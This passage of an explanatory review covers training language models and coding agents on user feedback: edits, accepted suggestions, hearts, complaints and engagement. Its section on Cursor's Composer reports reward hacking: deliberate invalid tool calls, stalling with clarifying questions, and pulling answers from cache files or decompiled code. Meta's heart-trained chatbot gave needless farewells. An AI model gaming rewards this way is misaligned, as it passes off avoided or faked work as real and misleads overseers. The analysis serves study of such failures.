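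### Storing preferences as text

A year earlier, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had introduced the summary and email tasks to test an approach that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their framework, PRELUDE, infers a description of the user's preference from past edits and adds it to the model's instructions. The algorithm that does this, CIPHER, goes through the following steps for each request:

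1. It finds the most similar past requests, up to five in the fullest version.
2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those requests into one description.
3. The assistant writes its response with this description in the prompt.
4. The user edits the response. If the changes are small, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. If they are large, it asks the language model what preference would explain them and stores the answer.

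CIPHER does not prompt the model to explain small edits, because the model would tend to infer that the user had no preference when the response already matched what the user wanted.

GPT-4 acted as both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles, and the assistant was not told each document's type. Over 200 requests, the best version of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails, compared with no learning. These reductions were about 37% and 78%, respectively, of what an assistant that knew the true preferences would have achieved.

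Summaries from baselines that inferred one preference for all documents needed 20% to 35% more editing than summaries produced without learning. As in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' pasta recipe example, a correction may not apply elsewhere, here even to another document by the same user.

The tests with people were small. Seven acquaintances of the research team compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority judged CIPHER's better than the strongest baseline's in 11. Three people also edited a mixture of summaries from CIPHER and from the assistant that knew the preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the other assistant's. But they were checking the summaries against a preference the researchers had given them, so the test does not show how well CIPHER would infer their own preferences.

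Gao and colleagues kept the weights fixed partly for safety. Developers test a model extensively before release, and retraining it for each user could invalidate the results. Those tests would not have covered every inferred preference, though. If a doctor kept deleting warnings from summaries because she already knew them, CIPHER might store "no warnings" and apply it to a leaflet for patients. This kind of drift is at least easy to find and correct, because the preference is stored as a sentence that the user can read and then edit or delete.

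### When a suggestion is worth showing

Code editors collect a simpler signal. The editor shows a suggested continuation in grey, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Acceptances are easy to record, but reading a bad suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it, so the system also has to learn when to show nothing.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out the condition for GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Suppose that it takes three seconds to check a suggestion, 20 seconds to write the code by hand and eight seconds to tidy up an accepted suggestion. Acceptance then saves 12 seconds of writing, at a cost of three seconds of checking whatever the outcome. Showing the suggestion saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 3/12, or 25%. In general the threshold is

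$$P^{*} = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time after rejection} - \text{editing time after acceptance}}$$

The team could not estimate these times reliably from Copilot's logs, so they concentrated on predicting acceptance. Their data covered 535 programmers at Microsoft and about 169,000 suggestions. In one setting, their filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in the test data, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. These figures imply that the acceptance rate among the remaining suggestions would rise from 22.5% to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, but their formula subtracts too few of the hidden suggestions that programmers had accepted. The filter would also have hidden about a fifth of all accepted suggestions, so programmers can lose help they used even when the acceptance rate rises substantially.

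Maximising acceptance can also favour fragments, because the first line of a long suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole. A system may therefore raise its acceptance rate by offering one line at a time. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and ranked the pieces with a model trained on acceptances. When the prompt already contained some of the code, the top-ranked piece came from the first fifth of the remaining solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of a word). They caution that Copilot's suggestions may have been short, in which case the model could have learned the bias from its training data.

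Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, does without a separate filter. As Jain explains, the company trains the model itself to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

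This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a policy that maximises reward makes no suggestion below that threshold. For any other threshold $t$, the developer could use rewards of $1 - t$ and $-t$. The real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. Rewarding longer suggestions could counteract the bias towards fragments, but Cursor has not published the formula.

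Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the model's adjustable numbers θ so as to raise the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta) \cdot R(s, a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is what the model did and $R$ is the reward. For each logged action, training takes the direction in θ that would make the action more probable, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results.

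Imagine that a single number controls how often the model shows a certain suggestion. The model currently shows it 60% of the time, and programmers accept it 10% of the time. With the S-shaped function from earlier, the slope of the log-probability of showing it is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Each acceptance therefore contributes 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, each rejection contributes −0.10, and silence contributes nothing. The average is

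$$0.6 \times (0.1 \times 0.30 - 0.9 \times 0.10) = -0.036$$

so the next update makes the suggestion rarer. If programmers accepted it half the time, the average would be +0.06 and the suggestion would become more common.

The 0.6 in this calculation has to be how often the current model shows the suggestion. If the logs came from an older version that showed it 90% of the time, the same calculation would give −0.054, and training would take too large a step. When there are many possible suggestions, old logs can also make the update go in the wrong direction. This is why Cursor trains Tab with on-policy data.

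The reward does not account for the feedback lost when the model shows no suggestion. Programmers then have nothing to accept or reject, so there is no evidence that a suggestion would have helped. If the model has almost stopped offering a certain kind of suggestion and programmers begin to want it, the feedback will be slow to reflect the change.

Jain reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers were interrupted less. If the old acceptance rate had been 25%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 28%. This is a better result than Mozannar and colleagues' filter would have achieved, since programmers seem to have lost little. But the figures are Cursor's own, without a sample size or margin of error,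 and they measure the behaviour that the company trained for. They don't measure whether programmers finished their work sooner or wrote better code.

### Training Composer on live sessions

An autocomplete model gets a response to each suggestion, whereas Cursor's coding agent, Composer, may read files, run commands and change code in several places before the programmer responds. Jackson and colleagues report that in each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

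One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail. Its tasks come from working sessions of the company's engineers. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two well-known public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Companion tests measure how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question.

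Such tests can stop an obviously worse version from reaching users, but slow decline is harder to stop. If each version only has to match the one before it, small losses can add up over many releases. A KL penalty has the same weakness if the developer resets its reference model at every update.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test with real users. Training on live sessions increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. Cursor does not say how many users took part, how long the test lasted or how uncertain the estimates are. The measures are not independent of the training, which also uses people's responses and the agent's edits. Some edits may also stay in the code because nobody has checked them.

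Cursor's later publications do not fill these gaps. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) focuses on training in simulated coding sessions and gives no new results for live training. Press coverage, such as The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), mainly summarises the company's announcement. The A/B results are therefore still Cursor's account of its own product, and an outsider would need Cursor's logs to check them.

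### Two reward hacks

Live training also produced reward hacking. Composer works on tasks by calling tools, for instance to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Discarding examples that contain broken calls can make those calls more common, even if training never rewards them. Suppose that Composer succeeds at a certain task 20% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has no effect on training. Every failed attempt makes genuine attempts less probable, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more probable. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but this mechanism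 would produce them without any planning by the model. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Programmers often want an agent to ask before it changes something important, so the first few extra questions may have been an improvement. But nothing in the reward would eventually discourage further questions, and Jackson and colleagues report that without intervention the share of responses containing edits falls steeply. They changed the reward function to stabilise that share.

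Both hacks exploited an option that earned zero reward. Tab's reward is deliberately zero when the model makes no suggestion, so that it holds back suggestions that would probably fail. Composer's engineers accidentally created similar options, and the model learned to use them on tasks where a real attempt was likely to score below zero.

### What users catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue it also makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, which alerts developers to the problem.

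Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Cursor says that monitoring caught the excess of clarifying questions, but doesn't say who discovered the broken tool calls. Both probably annoyed users, but annoyance can correct a model only if it affects the reward, and Cursor's software was discarding the examples that contained broken calls.

Simulated training also seems to miss fewer problems than the argument implies. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor deleted features from existing software and asked the model to rebuild them. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. No users were involved, but automated monitoring tools found both. While training Composer 2, Cursor's engineers also noticed that the model had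 begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and they added rewards to discourage such habits. In the cases where Cursor explains how it found a problem, it did so by monitoring the model's behaviour.

The argument is most convincing for failures that users notice quickly and can trace to the agent. A programmer will object if Composer keeps asking questions and never writes any code. She is much less likely to object to a security flaw in code that runs, or to a test that passes because it checks nothing. If she keeps the code, the edit counts in Composer's favour despite the flaw.

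Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, but a flaw in that edit may take a month to appear. At one release every five hours, the company could have updated the model more than 140 times by then, each time on data in which the flawed edit and others like it counted as successes.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work rather than each change. That should reveal some failures that a single edit doesn't show, but it will be harder to tell which of several hundred actions caused them. Cursor tried to solve this problem in simulation for Composer 2.5 by inserting a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to respond without the hint, using the model's output with the hint as the target. Like a user's edit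 to one sentence of an email, this corrects one step without penalising the whole session, but a person or program must find the mistake first.

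## Learning from ratings, reactions and follow-up messages

When a user edits a draft, the developer can compare the original with the user's version. A thumbs-up rates only one text, so it doesn't provide the pair that the Bradley-Terry formula needs.

DPO has the same problem, and the mathematics shows why. Suppose that a policy $\pi^{*}$ strikes the best balance between a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength β. Then for any request $x$ and reply $y$,

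$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \ln Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies to $x$ add up to one. It is the same for every reply to a given request, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one reply's score from another's. With a single reply it stays in the formula, and calculating it would mean adding up a term for every text the model could write.

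### Training on single ratings

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the missing second reply with a reference point. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, borrows from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised a reply's log-probability above the reference model's. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $h$ over the replies that the policy itself would write, which equals the KL divergence from the reference model. A rated reply then has the value

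$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h - z_0)\big) & \text{if the user liked it} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h)\big) & \text{if the user disliked it} \end{cases}$$

and training minimises the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies.

If a liked reply has $h$ at 5, $z_0$ at 1, β at 0.1 and a weight of 1, its value is 0.60. If training made everything the model writes more cheerful, $h$ might rise to 9 and $z_0$ to 5, and the value would still be 0.60. The policy can raise the value only by favouring the liked reply over its usual output. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require many fresh samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each request in a batch with a reply to a different request. The estimate is biased but takes little compute.

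The S-shaped curve also limits the influence of extreme cases. In DPO, the pairs that the policy gets most wrong have the most influence on training, whereas in KTO a rating has the most influence when $h$ is close to $z_0$. At a distance of 40, which a long reply can reach, its influence is only 7% of the maximum. If a user gives a terrible reply a thumbs-up by mistake, the rating therefore has little effect on training. Correct ratings that are hard to learn from also have little effect, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.

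Loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, has little role in practice. Kahneman and Tversky's median subject weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO's default weights are equal. When one kind of rating is scarcer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of liked and disliked replies. With one liked reply for every ten disliked ones, each liked reply should count 10 to 15 times as much. They suggest leaning the other way for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

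GPT-4 rated a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO above one trained with DPO on the complete pairs, even though the KTO model had only 10% of the good examples. In another test, a KTO model trained on only one reply per request beat a standard answer 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO, but the margins of error overlapped. On school mathematics problems, KTO learned from half as many replies and got 50% correct, against 40% for DPO.

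These results show that training does not need pairs, but most of the labels still came from existing comparison data, with the preferred reply relabelled as good and the other as bad. Ordinary users rate a reply only when they feel like it. Hearts would suit KTO particularly poorly, because it would treat every reply without a heart as bad. One heart per thousand replies is also far more unbalanced than the one-to-ten ratio in the experiment, and the recommended weight on hearted replies would be roughly 1,000 to 1,500. KTO is better suited to thumbs, since users can also mark replies they disliked.

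KTO is still in use. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* is part of a popular open-source library for training language models, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. Williams and colleagues also used KTO in their simulations of manipulative chatbots.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta also learned from single labels, but used them to train its reward model, P[Love]. The model scores several new replies to the same prompt, which allows comparisons that users never made. This works only if the model learns to recognise what users liked about a reply, rather than the effects of their mood or an earlier turn in the conversation.

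Han and colleagues tested the idea on a public set of paired comparisons. They deleted one reply from each pair at random, labelled the remaining replies good or bad, and trained a reward model on those labels. It picked the better of two replies about 3% less accurately than a model trained on intact pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. However, as in the KTO experiments, each label came from someone who had compared two replies.

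On new conversations, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. The two replies came from different conversations, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising conversations where people tend to give hearts. Hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the chatbot.

The team had considered other signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the tone of the next message and whether the user came back the next day. They wanted a signal that was common enough, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. After they adjusted for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day, hearts had the strongest positive association with retention.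 Thumbs-up had a weaker positive association, and thumbs-down had a negative one.

This does not establish that earning more hearts makes people stay, because someone who already likes talking to the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back. Hearts are also ambiguous, since people use them to say goodbye as well as to praise an answer. Users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but P[Love] distinguished poorly between accurate and inaccurate replies. Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably improve only tone and style.

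### What the hearts cost

The three versions in Meta's A/B test had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). Only the weight on hearts differed.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
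| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and they repeat the claim in their conclusion. In the abstract, they say only that the objectives need careful balancing. The table does not support the stronger claim. The version with 28% more hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and the milder version lost about 4%. Safety violations rose by more than 10% in both versions, though without margins of error it is hard to know how much of that is chance.

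The differences in helpfulness scores are more informative than the percentages, because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero is arbitrary. If we read the differences on the Bradley-Terry scale, the headline version's gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the version without heart training about 56% of the time. For the milder version, the gap is 0.07 and the figure is 52%. "Maintained" therefore fairly describes the milder version's helpfulness, but not the headline version's.

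Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the version with the larger weight, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. But the smaller weight had already produced more than half of the rise in the use of "bye", and both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. In 100,000 replies, the version with the larger weight earned about 28 extra hearts and wrote about 2,000 extra replies containing "bye".

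The way Meta combined its objectives may have made this easier, because each reward model had its own set of prompts. The safety model scored answers to adversarial requests, the helpfulness model scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems, and P[Love] scored answers to a sample of users' everyday prompts. A needless farewell in answer to an everyday prompt could therefore earn a high heart score without being scored for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would replace the weighted sum with a constraint.

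People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The team tried using a simple safety classifier to remove such cases from P[Love]'s training data, but this barely helped. They left most of the data unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to protect valid refusals. Any weight on hearts then works against that reward, and the developer has to decide how much of this effect to accept.

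The A/B result for the smaller weight is also less certain than it looks. Its 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.7% to one of 18.7%. Han and colleagues calculated this interval as if every prompt were an independent trial, but the test assigned users, not prompts, to the versions. One user may give dozens of hearts, so a million prompts contain less information than a million separate people would. If these repeated prompts raised the variance by 17%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level. Ten prompts per user, with a correlation of 0.02 between prompts from the same person, would raise it enough. The 28% gain is much more secure, because the variance would have to be about nine times as large before that gain lost significance.

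### What users write back

Follow-up messages are a much more plentiful source of feedback than hearts. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), another team at Meta, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs. Praise made up 1.25% of messages. Another 26.5% were renewed attempts at the same task with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything. The rest were first or new requests. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were renewed attempts with feedback.

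These shares are rough, because language models are not very good at spotting feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 108 conversations by hand and compared the labels with those from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the one Jin and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. By the human labels, 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat gave feedback, which included rephrasing a request or asking for more information.

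Users sometimes praise bad replies. Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS, a collection of conversations in which people were mainly testing and comparing chatbots. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering a request it should have refused, and some LMSYS users gave praise to encourage further harmful answers. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies, so they explain few of the complaints. But a developer who simply trains on praise will reward some successful attempts to get round a model's safety training, and hearts have the same bias against refusals.

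Different kinds of feedback can also favour opposite styles. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. It classed 84.5% as preferring a serious, professional tone and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. By contrast, training Meta's chatbot on heart reactions made it more bubbly. Some of this difference must come from the products, since WildChat users were often working on a task and many Meta AI users wanted company. But a developer who trained a general assistant on hearts would still give the most weight to the conversations in which people tend to send them.

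### Training on complaints

Users who complain often explain what was wrong, so a developer can use the complaint to produce a better reply. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the original request, the disappointing reply and the user's complaint, and asked for a new answer. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answer to the original request. For comparison, they trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint, and on answers to random requests. Each of these sets came from 20,000 conversations. They also trained a version with KTO, labelling replies that drew praise as good and replies that drew complaints as bad.

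The table gives their results for training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions, while WildBench uses longer, more complicated requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
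| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, written without them | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, written with them | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the user's complaint helped both Vicuna and Mistral on the short questions but hurt both on the harder ones, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. Mistral improved with every version of the training, but most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model, since training on that model's answers to random requests worked best on WildBench.

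One likely reason is that the trained model has to guess what the user left unsaid. Suppose someone asks for a chart and then complains that the vertical axis has no label. Adding the label improves the chart for any reader. But if the complaint is that the chart should be green, training teaches the model to draw green charts for people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that learning to infer unspoken wishes may weaken a model's attention to clear instructions. A separate test on LMSYS supports it. When a reward model was given only the original request, it scored the answer written with the complaint higher than one written without it 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, it did so 48% of the time. The noisy classifier probably contributed too, because it labelled some messages in the training data as complaints when they were not.

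Jin and colleagues had more success with a similar approach. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite its replies based on users' feedback, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also gave the model a short description of each user, drawn from that person's earlier conversations, so that it could connect a preference with the person who held it. OpenAI's o3 model compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original replies to 100 WildChat users. The win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. Rewriting the replies without feedback raised it to 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for less than a third of the gain.

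Filtering the rewrites mattered more. Jin and colleagues discarded a rewrite if an existing reward model, given the user's description, scored it below the original, and they applied further filters for overall quality. Training improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with the filters and by only 2.5 without them. The method therefore depends heavily on the existing reward model and learns mainly from user corrections which that model scores well. This protects against harmful or confused feedback, but it also discards good corrections that the reward model wrongly scores below the original.

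The data were also less natural than the study's title implies. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. The users' complaints were therefore about different replies from the ones the model learned to avoid. Ten recruited people preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's in 72.6% of comparisons, which is encouraging, but they were judging other people's conversations.

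### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on complaints without a rewrite, a label or a reward model. They rely on the fact that a language model often answers better once it has read the user's objection. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the reply and $o$ the user's next message. The method takes each token $y_i$ of the reply and computes

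$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The lower line is the probability that the model gives to the token normally, and the upper line is the probability when the user's next message is in the prompt as well. Training makes a token more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model says yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains that she wanted a single word. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.77 and lowers the probability of continuing after it from 0.60 to 0.03. The scores, which are the natural logs of the new probability divided by the old, are about +0.1 and −3.0, so training barely changes the answer and discourages the explanation. A thumbs-down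 would have counted against the whole reply.

The team applied the method to 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. The largest improvement was on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on this test, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The 8-billion-parameter version improved on all five measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Two models from another family barely changed on most of these measures. The data were off-policy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies, not the models being trained. The published method for live use learns from a model's own replies and may do better.

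Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the score for a whole reply equals the reward this user would give it, minus a normalising term. The method therefore trains the model towards what the user would reward, even when the user is wrong. If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, and the model tends to give way to such objections, training will make the wrong answer more likely next time, before anyone has objected.

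### Sorting corrections from personal wishes

A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. If the woman with the birthday message had asked for no more than 30 words and received 50, she might reply that the text is too long, that it should mention her sister's dog, and that she also needs a cake recipe. The chatbot should learn from the first complaint to keep to word limits in general, but it should apply the request about the dog only to her message.

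In August 2026, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, proposed a method called SLIFT that separates such requests before training. It splits each message into parts and compares each part with all the replies that would fully satisfy the original request:

- If every such reply would have the requested property, the part is a Fix, like the limit of 30 words.
- If only some of them would, it is a Spec, like the dog.
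- If the part is unclear, contradictory or about something else, it is Null, like the cake.

SLIFT trains two small sets of additional weights on top of a frozen model. The "Generalist" learns from Fixes by the hindsight method, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The "Specialist" learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's reply, and either leaves the reply alone or suggests a change, which the Generalist then makes. Nulls affect neither. In the tests, the Specialist changed fewer than a fifth of the replies.

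With real WildChat feedback, SLIFT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by about 3.8 points on an instruction-following test and 2.5 points on AlpacaEval. Its win rate against the replies in the original logs rose by only about one point. When Li and colleagues sent Fixes and Specs through the same set of weights, the model lost about half its gain in instruction-following, which supports separating them. Teaching the Specialist when to make changes but not when to hold back lowered the instruction-following score by 12 points.

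One of the models being trained classified about 19% of the parts of real users' messages as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that nearly half of feedback should apply to everyone, which is much higher than 19%, but they classified whole corrections and complaints, after removing unrelated messages.

Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with the simulated feedback used in many experiments. Another language model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it explained the problem. Simulated feedback met all four criteria in 97.0% of tasks, and real feedback in 50.4%. Matching the two sets by task type narrowed the gap only slightly, to 96.7% against 54.0%. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore learn much less from real ones.

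SLIFT defines a Fix only by what the user asked for. If someone requests dangerous instructions and complains that the model left out a crucial step, the complaint counts as a Fix, because every reply that fully satisfied the request would include that step. Sorting feedback by how widely it applies therefore does not remove feedback that a model should not follow at all, though the penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour might limit the damage.

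## When immediate choices differ from considered judgement

Clicks, hearts and accepted suggestions record a user's reaction within seconds. An hour later, the user may judge the experience differently, for example after watching twelve videos when they meant to watch one. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. A developer who trains on behaviour alone assumes that choices are a good enough guide to what users want.

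### Two selves, one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have hoped the host would move the bowl away instead. If he had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would be fine.

In their model, each user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 thinks ahead and tries to maximise the total value of the visit, and its preferences count as the user's own. Four numbers describe a session of, say, short videos:

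- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of a video to system 2;
- $W$ is what the same time would be worth elsewhere;
- $q$ is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more;
- $p$ is the chance that a video hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. At first the user gets value from the videos. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, with a net gain of $\bar{v} - W$ from each. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to hook her. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, and each one costs her $W$. Therefore

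$$\text{welfare} = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad\quad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If the expected welfare is negative, system 2 keeps the user from opening the app. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy, but it observes only how long they stay. The table shows the effects of changing the platform's content when $W = 1$.

| Content | $\bar{v}$ | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Welfare |
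|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An A/B test of average session length would show the same 50% gain whether the platform had made its videos interesting for longer or more moreish. The first change raises welfare by half, and the second lowers it by a quarter. If the platform keeps raising $p$, sessions get longer until they reach six videos and the user gains nothing from them. Just beyond that point she deletes the app, although every measurement had been improving for months.

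Padded content, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, harms users even when they aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish (more tempting to keep consuming on impulse) or hold her for longer with less value per item.

More detailed session logs may not help. In the model, swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged, because the length is the sum of the two phases, regardless of which is longer. No analysis of session lengths could therefore distinguish two platforms that differ only by this swap, even though their welfare can differ. With $\bar{v}$ at 3, the average session is five videos whether $q$ is 0.75 and $p$ is 0.5 or the reverse, but welfare is 7 in the first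 case and 1 in the second.

Maximising engagement still comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Some moreishness can even be good for users. Suppose catchier videos are also more enjoyable on reflection, so that $\bar{v}$ is $3 + 2p$. Welfare rises from 4 to 5 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls as $p$ increases further.

### The Twitter audit

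*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) examined whether Twitter's feed exploits users' impulses. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow.

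Participants then went through all these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility to the other side and how it made them feel about that side.

Milli and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations of the scores in the chronological feed. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. Readers also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The team had expected them to feel happier but less angry, since a platform presumably wants them to come back.

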